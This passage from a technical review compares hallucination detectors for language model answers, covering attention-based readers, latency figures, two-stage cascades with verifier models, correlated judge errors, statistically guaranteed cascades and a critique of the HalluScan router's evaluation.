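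Singh and colleagues trained such detectors on 72,135 labelled examples, using seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth fell between 0.814 and 0.837, so scores varied by only 2.3 points across an eighteen-fold range in size. The smallest reader scored 0.825, higher than four of the larger ones. The researchers highlight that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (0.822) scored higher than one with 8 billion (0.819), but a gap of 0.003 on about 2,260 test responses could easily be chance.

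All seven detectors also use HHEM's score and simple measures of length and word overlap, which don't depend on the reader. These shared inputs may explain some of the similarity, but probably not much, because features based on attention accounted for more than 88% of the total feature importance in one of the detector's classifiers.

The detectors were less accurate on data outside their training set. On LLM-AggreFact, their balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck. Singh and colleagues attribute this to source length, since they cut sources to 1,200 characters in training and those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. They expect training on longer sources to close most of the gap, but have not yet shown this.

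Singh and colleagues do not report how much delay the detector adds. The reader processes the text once and generates no text, so its computation should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the model. The smallest reader would then need about an eighteenth of the computation of the largest for almost the same AUROC. But the detector also has to run HHEM and record the attention in every layer, so it will be slower than the reader alone.

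### Why published delays are hard to compare

Reported delays for the open version of HHEM range from 25 ms on an RTX 4090 to nearly 1.5 seconds on a Xeon processor. The model is the same, so the 60-fold gap must come from the hardware, the text length and how the testers ran it.

Processing time can grow faster than text length, because these models compare tokens with one another and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Liu, Chen and colleagues timed a classifier similar to those in HaluGate on a CPU. It took 120 ms for 512 tokens and 2,664 ms for 4,096 tokens, or 22 times as long for eight times as much text. vLLM's figure for a text about as long as the second is only 125 ms, so it was probably measured on a GPU, although vLLM describes HaluGate in its announcement as needing only a CPU.

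The number of simultaneous requests matters just as much. The next table shows median delays reported by Liu, Chen and colleagues for texts of about 4,000 tokens. The classifiers and software differed but were all of the same general type.

| Hardware | Requests at once | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X, a data-centre graphics card | 1 | 51 ms |
| AMD MI300X | 20 | 521 ms |
| NVIDIA L4, a smaller data-centre card | 1 | 955 ms |
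| Ordinary processor | 1 | 2,664 ms |
| NVIDIA L4 | 10 | 9,389 ms |

In the test in the last row, the card also ran out of memory on 7% of requests. Reported delays differ widely even for the gate. vLLM reports 12 ms on a CPU, while Liu, Chen and colleagues report 55 ms on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre card that should be much faster. Longer prompts or other classifiers running at the same time could explain the difference.

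A detector's measured speed depends on batch size, the number of texts a card processes together. A larger batch usually raises the number of checks per second, but each user may wait longer. The average number of checks in progress equals the number completed per second multiplied by the delay. Yang and Huang report 118 checks per second at 85 ms each, which implies 118 × 0.085 ≈ 10 checks at a time. Their figures for the other detectors also imply about ten, even for GPT-4o, whose speed they say depended on the provider's rate limits. They may therefore have calculated the checks per second from the delay instead of measuring them. If 85 ms is the time for one check running alone, a card running one check at a time completes only about 12 per second, and a service with 118 requests per second would need ten cards instead of one.

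## A two-stage check that consults a second model only when the first is uncertain

HaluGate's gate decides from the question alone whether an answer needs checking. A cascade can instead run a detector that takes little compute on every answer and pass on only those the detector can't settle. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built one for closed-book questions in *Verify when Uncertain*. The first stage measures how strongly a model's answers to the same question agree. The cascade accepts the answer if they agree strongly and flags it if they disagree strongly. Otherwise, it puts the question to a second model.

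The researchers turned to a second model because they found little room to improve detection using the first model alone. To estimate the best result that any agreement score could reach, they trained a neural network on labelled answers to predict errors from the pattern of agreement. In every setting they tried, the best existing score came very close to this estimate. The estimate rose when they added a second model's answers.

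### Agreement within one model and between two

The target, which is the model under test, answers the question m more times at a high level of randomness. An entailment classifier then gives each pair of samples a value E(a, b) between 0 and 1 for how far a implies b. The first statistic is the average lack of agreement:

S_self = 1 − (1/m²) × Σⱼ Σₖ E(aⱼ, aₖ)

For the other statistic, a second model (the verifier) also answers the question m times, and the classifier compares each of its answers b with each of the target's:

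S_cross = 1 − (1/m²) × Σⱼ Σₖ E(aⱼ, bₖ)

Both values are near 0 when the answers agree and near 1 when they don't. The researchers used m = 10, so each statistic takes ten generations and 100 comparisons.

In one example, the question is who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". The target model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the right answer, once. With a perfect classifier, 9 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 82 of the 100 pairs would agree, so S_self would be 0.18. All ten answers from the verifier, the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, named Rea. Only 10 of the 100 pairs between the models would then agree, so S_cross would be 0.90. The target's answers therefore look fairly reliable when compared with each other, but not when compared with the verifier's. The measured values were 0.183 for S_self and 0.922 for S_cross.

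*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models share this kind of error. It called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected these errors about as badly as guessing, or worse, as with the repeated errors described earlier. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones. However, when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Part of the reason is surely that Llama is larger and gets more questions right. In a small test of four verifiers, the best was a larger model from a different family.

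### Setting the thresholds

Xue and colleagues' cascade has three thresholds:

1. If S_self is below t₁, it accepts the answer.
2. If S_self is above t*, it flags the answer.
3. Otherwise it calls the verifier, and flags the answer unless S_cross is below t₂.

The developer first chooses the escalation rate p, the share of answers that go to the verifier. Once t₁ is fixed, p determines t*. For example, if p is 40%, t₁ is 0.10, and 35% of validation scores are below 0.10, then t* is the score that 75% of validation scores fall below.

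Many combinations of t₁ and t₂ produce the same false positive rate. The researchers tried a grid of them on 400 labelled validation answers, kept the combination with the highest recall at each false positive rate, and tested those on 400 answers to different questions. These thresholds worked nearly as well as thresholds chosen on the test questions themselves. This experiment is better evidence than the accompanying theorem. With 20 candidates for each threshold and 200 wrong answers among the 400, the theorem allows the test AUROC to be 0.35 lower than the validation AUROC, which is more than the largest gain from adding the verifier.

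The verifier can't catch an error in an answer whose S_self is below the first threshold, t₁. If t₁ is 0.10, the song answer goes to Mixtral, and the resulting S_cross of 0.922 exposes the error. If t₁ is 0.20, the cascade accepts the answer without consulting Mixtral. An error that the target repeats in all ten samples has an S_self close to 0, so the cascade accepts it at almost any t₁. To catch such errors, a developer has to set t₁ near zero, but this would also send most correct answers to the verifier, since they are usually consistent too.

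### What the verifier's calls bought

This is probably why the cascade needed so many calls. The next table shows the escalation rate needed to achieve a given share of the largest AUROC improvement, averaged over the target models, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the verifier.

| Question set | Largest gain in AUROC | 70% of the gain | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 62.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
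| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 53.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

If the gain grew in proportion to the calls, 70% of the gain would take 70% of the calls. Choosing the uncertain answers takes fewer, so it clearly helps. On TriviaQA, making 43% of the calls raised AUROC by about 0.07. But the table hardly supports Xue and colleagues' description of the cost as very low, because keeping 95% of the gain saved only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls.

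The saving in total computation is smaller still, because the first stage runs on every question. The researchers estimate the added computation, relative to the first stage, as p × (verifier size / target size). For a target with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 70 billion, checking everything takes 11 times as much computation as the first stage alone, and a cascade with p = 78.5% takes 8.9 times as much, a saving of 20%. If the two models are the same size, the saving is 11%.

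With a weak verifier, the best escalation rate p may be an intermediate one. When Llama-2-13b checked Llama-3-70B, performance rose with the first calls to the verifier, then fell as calls increased. Mixtral gave the best performance for its compute because it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The same accounting applies to any pair of detectors. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per answer, the expensive stage costs c₂, and the escalation rate is e, the average cost is:

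c₁ + e × c₂

Recall depends on what stage one does with the unsupported answers. If it flags a share f of them and escalates a share u, and the expensive stage has a recall of r on the escalated ones, then:

recall = f + u × r

The remaining share, 1 − f − u, is lost for good.

Take 10,000 answers, of which 500 are unsupported, a first stage that costs 1 unit per answer and a judge that costs 100. Stage one sorts the answers as follows:

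| Stage one's decision | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6,650 | 50 |
| Flag | 190 | 200 |
| Escalate | 2,660 | 250 |

The judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among the 2,910 answers it receives, it catches 225 of the 250 errors and wrongly flags 133 of the 2,660 supported answers. Adding the flags from stage one gives the totals in the first row below.

| Method | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision | Cost in units |
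|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 425 | 75 | 323 | 57% | 301,000 |
| Judge alone | 450 | 50 | 475 | 49% | 1,000,000 |

The cascade costs 70% less than running the judge on every answer, but it misses 25 more errors. It also raises fewer false alarms, because stage one clears 6,650 supported answers without sending them to the judge, which would have wrongly flagged about 333 of them.

The cascade is worthwhile if it saves more than the additional missed errors cost. At one cent per judge call, it saves about $70 in calls. It also spares a reviewer 152 false alarms, or 7.6 hours at three minutes each, and at any ordinary wage that time is worth more than the saved calls. If the reviewer is paid $20 an hour, the total saving is about $222, or $9 for each additional missed error.

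### When the two stages make the same mistakes

These totals assume that the judge is as accurate on escalated answers as on the rest, and that its errors are independent of stage one's. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because stage one escalates the answers it is uncertain about, and many of those are hard for the judge too.

On its own, the judge misses 50 of the 500 errors. The cascade's result depends on where those 50 fall:

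| Position of the judge's 50 misses | Cleared by stage one | Flagged by stage one | Escalated | Caught by the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 5 | 20 | 25 | 425 |
| Half are errors that stage one clears | 25 | 11 | 14 | 436 |
| All are escalated errors | 0 | 0 | 50 | 400 |

In the middle row, half of the judge's misses (25 errors) are also stage one's misses, and the rest are spread evenly over the other errors. The cascade catches more errors here than it does with independent stages. The judge would have missed those 25 errors anyway, so the cascade loses less by not consulting it on the errors stage one clears. But the overlap also makes lowering the threshold less useful. If the developer lowered it enough to send all 50 cleared errors to the judge, the judge would catch 25 of them, compared with 45 if the stages were independent.

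The bottom row shows the effect of harder cases. The judge's recall on escalated errors falls to 80%, and the cascade catches 400 errors. If the judge's false positive rate on escalated answers also doubles to 10%, the cascade raises 456 false alarms and loses most of its advantage over the judge alone.

An overlap of one half is realistic. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between the two stages' misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models from seven families on an entailment task. For k judges with an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

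k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and two are equivalent to 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested cascades of current models. Jev or Perplexity Decider, the decision models described earlier, first graded essays, chats and other texts, then passed uncertain cases to a language model. A cascade would never escalate the errors that Jev made with the most confidence. When three language models judged those cases, they repeated Jev's errors in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated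 to Jev's. For Perplexity Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Where several people had rated the same item, they had also disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors, so the models may sometimes have been right.

The cascades saved money but hardly improved accuracy, because the judges made such similar errors. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds on the test data, no cascade that passed cases to a fast, low-priced language model beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Their task was grading against a rubric, so the figures may differ for detecting unsupported content.

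Tan and colleagues' 9.6% comes from a different kind of task, so it may not contradict these results. An open question has many possible wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong will often disagree, which is less likely when a judge chooses from only two or three labels. Xue and colleagues' verifier also answers the question without seeing the target's answer, while a judge sees that answer first and may accept a wrong answer because it is fluent. These differences could be a reason to prefer independent answers to verdicts in the closed-book setting. Models that answer independently can still share errors, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so a stronger verifier may also be less independent.

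Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for this effect. It gives the gain from escalating low-confidence cases instead of random ones, averaged over all escalation rates:

average gain = q₁(1 − q₁)(A₁ − ½) − q₂(1 − q₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of cases that stages one and two get right. A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs with which stage one's confidence separates right from wrong results in stage one and stage two, respectively. With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.9 and A₁ = 0.8, the gain is 4.8 percentage points if stage one's confidence does not predict stage two's errors (A₂ = 0.5), but only 2.1 points if it predicts both stages' errors equally well (A₂ = 0.8). A confidence score that mostly measures how hard a question is can therefore do very well in a test of stage one but be a poor guide to which cases to escalate.

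Bouchard's experiments used question-answering models, not detectors. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and improved it by at most 0.43 points in the other 17.

### When a cascade costs more than it saves

A cascade is cheaper than its expensive stage alone only if c₁ + e × c₂ is less than c₂, which means:

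e < 1 − c₁/c₂

If the first stage costs 1 and the judge costs 100, the cascade is cheaper than the judge alone at any escalation rate below 99%. If the first stage costs half as much as the judge, the limit is 50%. A cascade that starts with repeated sampling can easily cost more than the judge alone. This happens whenever ten further samples cost more than one judge call, even if the cascade never escalates anything.

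Published estimates of the compute a two-stage check needs can omit a large part of it. Xue and colleagues leave out the entailment comparisons because they assume that questions are as long as the models can accept. When questions and answers are equally long, by their formula, the 100 comparisons take 10 × (classifier size / verifier size) times as much compute as the verifier's samples. Their classifier has about 0.9 billion parameters, so with a 7-billion-parameter verifier the comparisons would take 1.3 times as much compute as the samples.

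The choice of baseline matters too. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the cost of a cascade with any number of stages. Each stage's cost counts only for the share of answers that reach it:

C = c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …

where β₁ is the share that stage one passes on, β₂ is the share of those that stage two passes on, and so on. This can never exceed the cost of running every detector on every answer, and in the paper's example it was 28% lower. But few developers would run every detector on every answer. The more useful comparison is with the best single detector, and a cascade can lose that one.

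A cascade also saves little if the first stage's confidence is uninformative. With Jev as the first stage, Rao and Callison-Burch's cascades matched the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of nine datasets. But on one set of essays by English learners, Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 for separating its right and wrong grades, so the cascade had to escalate nearly everything and cost 99.8% as much as the language model. With Perplexity Decider as the first stage, the cascade cost only 0.3% as much on the same essays, but only because Decider was much more accurate there than the language models, and a developer in that position doesn't need a cascade.

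A two-stage check can work well with few calls to the second model. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a nearly free first-stage score based on word frequencies. On FRANK, a set of summaries with labelled errors, sending 10% of inputs to an expensive detector kept most of that detector's accuracy, but the trade-off between cost and accuracy worsened quickly when more inputs were sent. Developers can find where this happens on their own data by running both stages once on a labelled sample, then calculating the result for every threshold without further model calls.

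### Cascades with guarantees

Thresholds that perform well on a labelled sample can fail on new answers, and uncalibrated ones fail more often. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tests a common shortcut: trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence is at least 0.85 and expecting 85% agreement with people. On two of four datasets, agreement fell below 85% in every run.

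*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a statistical bound to set how confident a model must be for its answer to be accepted. Its cascade predicts which of two responses people prefer, and passes uncertain cases from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is also uncertain, the cascade gives no verdict. For each confidence threshold, the researchers count the errors among the labelled cases that a model would decide itself, then compute the highest true error rate compatible with that count. For example, 59 such cases without an error rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 5% error rate would get all 59 right only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The researchers start with the strictest threshold and relax it until the bound reaches the chosen limit.

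On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, the researchers used 500 labelled cases and a target of 85% agreement with people. The cascade met the target in 91% of runs, just above the guaranteed 90%. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the verdicts, but the cascade gave no verdict on 37% of the cases. To measure confidence, each judge answered five times with different examples of human preferences in its prompt, which made the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one answer per judge, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4 once and gave verdicts on almost as many cases as before. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to choosing the best of several responses.

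*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied the idea to factual answers. A judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the judge reads three web search results and decides again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the answer goes to a person. The researchers choose the two thresholds together so that the error rate among all accepted verdicts stays below a limit.

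With a limit of 20%, search raised the share of Qwen3-8B's Natural Questions answers that the judge Qwen3-14B could settle from 14% to 81%. With a limit of 5%, no judge settled more than 21% of the answers on any question set. Even at 10%, Qwen3-14B left 22% of Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers unsettled. For 10,000 answers, that would leave 2,200 unsettled. At three minutes each, they would take 110 hours of work, which would cost far more than the judge.

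The thresholds also don't minimise searches, because the method maximises the number of settled answers without penalising searches. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B could settle more than 80% of answers from memory within the 20% limit, but the two-threshold version settled only 45% that way and searched for the rest.

The guarantee also applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The researchers instead try many pairs on the same labelled data and keep the best, which can favour a pair that was lucky. They offer a stricter version that corrects for this selection. On average over 100 random splits, the measured error rates stayed at or below the limit, even about three months later, when most of the search results had changed. But an average doesn't show how often a single calibration would exceed the limit.

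A limit on the overall error rate is the wrong guarantee for detecting rare errors, and plain accuracy is a poor measure, because a detector that never flags anything can do well on both. In the worked example, such a detector is wrong 5% of the time, which is better than the judge alone at 5.3% and worse than the cascade at about 4.0%.

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) presents BARGAIN, a method that lets the user set a target for accuracy, precision or recall. It starts with the cases on which the cheap model is most confident, checks a sample of them against the expensive model, and moves to less confident cases as long as the target holds. It made up to 86% fewer calls to the expensive model than an earlier method with weaker guarantees. But the targets measure agreement with the expensive model, so the cascade inherits that model's errors. A cascade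 that flags nothing can also still meet an accuracy target. The judge in the worked example flags 925 of 10,000 answers, so such a cascade would agree with it 90.75% of the time and meet a target of 90%.

A recall target avoids this, but it is hard to guarantee when errors are rare. Zeighami and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of sampling methods, guaranteeing recall on every possible dataset means accepting low precision on datasets with few positive cases. They therefore let users weaken the guarantee by ignoring score ranges where positives are scarce. This works well when nearly all positives have high scores, but in a cascade like Xue and colleagues', the errors that a model repeats consistently have low scores, as do many correct answers.

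A developer can use labelled errors to check how often stage one clears unsupported answers. Showing with 95% confidence that it clears at most 5% of them requires at least 59 unsupported answers, with none cleared. Finding 59 means labelling about 1,180 randomly chosen answers if 5% are unsupported, or about 2,950 if 2% are. Labelling only suspicious answers would find errors faster, but it would leave out those that stage one clears.

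## A router that picks one detector for each question

A router predicts how risky an answer is before any detector runs, whereas a cascade runs its first detector on every answer. The router then picks one detector and accepts its score. HalluScan, a benchmark from May 2026, includes a router called Adaptive Detection Routing. It was about 1.7 times cheaper than running the benchmark's best detector on every answer, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634. Going by the benchmark's own figures, picking detectors at random would have done about as well.

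### How the router chooses

A router could help because different detectors work best on different tasks. *OpenHalDet* compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. For Qwen3-8B, asking the model whether its own answer was true had an AUROC of 0.77 on question answering but 0.57 on answers written from retrieved passages. Perplexity, which needs no extra model call, scored 0.67 and 0.69 on the same two tasks. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found a similar split among scores computed from a model's internal states. On the most severe factual errors, two scores reached 0.92 for maths, while a different one was best for history, at 0.75.

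HalluScan's router works in three steps:

1. A program extracts features such as the grammatical complexity of the question, its subject area, the length of the answer, and whether numbers or citations appear.
2. A classifier built from many small decision trees turns these features into a risk between 0 and 1.
3. If the risk is above 0.7, the router uses self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in its own answer. Between 0.4 and 0.7, it uses self-consistency, a form of repeated sampling. At 0.4 or below, it uses an entailment classifier.

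Suppose the museum answer from earlier gets a risk of 0.35 and the entailment classifier then gives it a score of 0.5. A cascade would run a second check because that score is uninformative, but the router has already picked its one detector and keeps the score. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of systems that choose which model answers a question, describes hybrids that choose again after each response, which would avoid this problem.

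The router also returns scores from three detectors whose scales differ. In HalluScan, self-evaluation probabilities were off by 0.39 on average, so a self-evaluation score of 0.6 and an entailment score of 0.6 can mean different things. A developer would have to calibrate each detector before applying one threshold to all three.

### Whether the router beats a cheaper detector

HalluScan measures cost in extra calls to the language model. The router sends 40% of answers to entailment, which needs no extra calls, and the rest to detectors that need five. The router therefore averages 0.6 × 5 = 3 extra calls per answer. Making five calls for every answer would take 5/3 times as many, which matches the reported saving of about 1.7 times.

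| Method | Extra calls per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 5 | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.638 |
| Router | 3 | 0.634 |
| Entailment | 0 | 0.584 |

Self-consistency alone is slightly more accurate than the router, but it costs as much as self-evaluation. Entailment is the only detector in the table that costs less. The router makes 60% of the calls that self-evaluation would need and gets 48% of self-evaluation's improvement over entailment alone.

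A developer could do better than that without a risk classifier. Sending a random 60% of answers to self-evaluation and the other 40% to entailment also takes three calls on average, and its AUROC is:

0.6 × 0.688 + 0.4 × 0.584 = 0.646

A weighted average is correct here if the developer sets the two thresholds so that both detectors have the same false positive rate, say 10%. The mixture then also has a false positive rate of 10%, and its recall is the weighted average of the two recalls. This holds at every false positive rate, so the area under the mixture's curve is the weighted average of the two areas.

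The gap between 0.646 and 0.634 is too small to show that the router is worse than chance selection. But the 0.634 is an estimate, and it may itself be a weighted average of the three detectors' AUROCs. That average would be exactly 0.634 if 35% of answers went to self-evaluation, 25% to self-consistency and 40% to entailment. The figure would then not measure how well the router chooses, because any router that used those shares would get the same result. The whole gap would come from the middle tier, which sends answers to a less accurate detector that costs the same as the best one.

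Routers that choose between language models have often failed to outperform simpler methods. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), sending difficult questions to the stronger model was no more accurate than random routing at the same cost. According to the paper, both models probably fail on the hardest questions, so paying for the stronger one gains little.

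A high risk means only that the answer is likely to be wrong. Like the confidence scores in a cascade, it doesn't show whether self-evaluation would judge the answer better than entailment would. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) makes this distinction for systems in which models work together on reasoning problems. In its tests, two trained routers solved about 61% of the problems, while a simple reference rule solved 65%.

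### How the costs were counted

Another version of the HalluScan paper shows how much the result depends on the definition of cost. It tested four larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, and measured cost in seconds. By this measure, entailment was one of the slowest detectors, at 18.5 seconds per answer, while self-consistency took less than a millisecond. However, the self-consistency time includes only comparing the samples, not generating them.

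The router in that version sent the riskiest 20% of answers to retrieval-based verification, which searches for evidence and then runs an entailment check. This was slower and less accurate than entailment on the supplied evidence, taking 18.9 seconds rather than 18.5, with an AUROC of 0.66 rather than 0.88. The router reportedly halved the time relative to entailment, to 9.4 seconds, while AUROC fell to 0.85, but the published shares and delays imply about 10.3 seconds. The test used only eight questions from each of three datasets, which is too few to support a difference of 0.03 in AUROC.

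For the version with small models, the cost table lists five calls for self-evaluation, although a model can normally rate its confidence in one. The paper's discussion also attributes self-evaluation's consistent results to embedding similarity between responses, which sounds more like repeated sampling. If self-evaluation does use five samples, a developer could reuse them to compute the self-consistency score without making more calls.

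### Questions that give away the errors

The 600 answers in the small-model version came from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answering 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from ARC-Challenge and 50 from Natural Questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 93% of the answers were wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, five of the 200 answers (2.5%) were wrong.

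These error rates differ so much that a detector could do well without reading the answers. Suppose it gave every TruthfulQA answer a high score, every Natural Questions answer a medium one and every ARC-Challenge answer a low one. If half the Natural Questions answers were wrong, there would be 291 wrong answers and 309 right ones in total, or 89,919 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. This detector would rank about 81,160 of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC would be at least 0.90 whatever the error rate on Natural Questions, far above the 0.688 of the best real detector.

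The router's risk classifier takes the subject area as a feature, so it can probably learn this pattern. If so, using the predicted risk as the error score might have beaten all six detectors in the benchmark with no extra calls. It would be a poor detector elsewhere, because real users' questions don't divide into one group that the model nearly always gets wrong and another that it nearly always gets right.

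The router's training is another reason to doubt that its choices would carry over to new questions. The researchers say they trained the classifier on the full benchmark results. If those include the answers used to evaluate the router, the training data already showed which of those answers were wrong. A fair test would train the classifier on some questions and evaluate it on others, preferably from a different dataset.

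Pooling the three datasets also affects which detector looks best. Self-consistency did better than self-evaluation on Natural Questions (0.64 against 0.56) and on ARC-Challenge (0.93 against 0.72), though the ARC-Challenge comparison rests on five errors. When the researchers averaged over each combination of model and dataset instead of pooling all the answers, self-consistency came first, with 0.686 against 0.627 for self-evaluation. The router still uses self-evaluation only for the riskiest answers.

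The labels may be wrong too. Three of the four models made no errors on their 50 ARC-Challenge questions, which is hard to believe for such small models on a set chosen to be difficult. HalluScan labels answers by comparing them automatically with reference answers. Valjakka and colleagues found that such labels agreed with a human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other. *The Illusion of Progress* found that labels based on word overlap missed many errors that people noticed.

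Wrong labels pull a detector's measured AUROC towards 0.5. If a is the share of answers labelled unsupported that are really supported, b is the share labelled supported that are really unsupported, and the mislabelling is unrelated to the detector's scores, then:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.4, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.56. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, seem to have had this problem on TruthfulQA. Their automatic labels, also based on word overlap, counted 59.5% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as correct, although published results for models of this size are below 30%. Their four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. HalluScan tested four models, including Qwen2.5-3B, and counted only 7% of their TruthfulQA answers as correct.

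### Three detectors with reversed scores

An AUROC below 0.5 means that, more often than not, a detector rates a supported answer as more suspect than an unsupported one. Reversing the detector's scores changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A, so 0.30 becomes 0.70. HalluScan concluded that three of its six detectors ranked answers in the wrong direction on small models, and reversed their scores after seeing the labels. The three were semantic entropy (how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings), the judge and retrieval-based verification.

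They attribute the semantic entropy result to small models phrasing correct answers in more varied ways than wrong ones. They say the judge and retrieval-based verification gave nearly the same score to every answer.

The pooled results offer little support for a real reversal. If the researchers reversed every score, the original AUROCs follow from the published ones:

| Detector | Before reversal | After reversal |
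|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| Judge | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| Retrieval-based verification | 0.546 | 0.454 |

The reversal made the pooled result worse for retrieval-based verification. The other two detectors had AUROCs so close to 0.5 that chance could easily explain whether they fell above or below it, since random scores on 600 answers would often produce an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55.

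The reversals look larger within single datasets, but the evidence for them is weaker. Semantic entropy went from 0.30 to 0.70 on ARC-Challenge, which had only five errors. Retrieval-based verification went from 0.38 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, which had only about 14 correct answers for comparison. Random scores would give a result at least that far from 0.5 about one time in eight in each case.

The reversal seems to have broken a working detector for Qwen2.5-3B, the largest of the four models tested. With the reversal, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.307 on TruthfulQA and 0.385 on Natural Questions for this model. Without it, the AUROCs would have been 0.693 and 0.615. Mittal and Mittal also found that semantic entropy worked in the normal direction for this model, with an AUROC of 0.892 on TriviaQA, though only five of its 200 answers there counted as correct.

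*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 on TriviaQA and about 0.69 to 0.74 on two sets of biomedical and medical questions. For Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same three sets. Llama answered 64% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in this study, but only 6% in Mittal and Mittal's. They had compressed the model to fit on small devices, but compression alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, so their TriviaQA labels or prompts may also have been at fault. Small models therefore don't generally reverse semantic entropy's ranking of answers, although some of HalluScan's models are smaller than any of these.

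### Choosing a direction without labelled answers

A developer without labelled answers can't tell from a detector's scores whether it tends to rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.30 and the developer sends the highest-scoring tenth of answers to a reviewer, the reviewer will probably see fewer errors than in a random tenth, while the lowest-scoring answers go out unchecked.

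Reversing the scores in advance because they were reversed on a benchmark is no safer, as the results for Qwen2.5-3B show. The direction can also depend on the kind of error. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, some scores performed far below chance on one kind of faulty answer, although every score worked better on more severe factual errors. A detector could therefore change direction if a model starts making a different kind of mistake.

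Published tables may not show when a detector ranks answers in the wrong direction. OpenHalDet's main table has more than 500 AUROCs, with over 30 between 0.50 and 0.52 and none below 0.50. A detector that works no better than chance should fall below 0.50 about half the time, so OpenHalDet probably chose each detector's direction after seeing the labels. This makes useless detectors look better than they are. With five errors among 200 answers, as on ARC-Challenge, random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.60 after the better direction was chosen.

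A small labelled sample is enough to check the direction of a useful detector. If the detector's true AUROC is 0.70, a sample of 12 unsupported and 12 supported answers will give an AUROC above 0.5 at least 95% of the time. If 5% of answers are unsupported, finding 12 of them means labelling about 240 answers. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.55, which is barely better than guessing, the developer would need about 180 of each, which means labelling about 3,600 answers.

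The developer has to repeat the check for each model. Mittal and Mittal ranked four detectors on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and the order nearly reversed between the two models. Semantic entropy came last for Llama and first for Qwen. The reversal may be due to chance, because two unrelated rankings of four detectors would disagree that strongly one time in six, and the differences between detectors on each model were within the margin of error. A router also multiplies the work, because each of its three detectors needs enough labelled errors among the answers the router would send to it.

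## A two-pass audit of a medical assistant's answers

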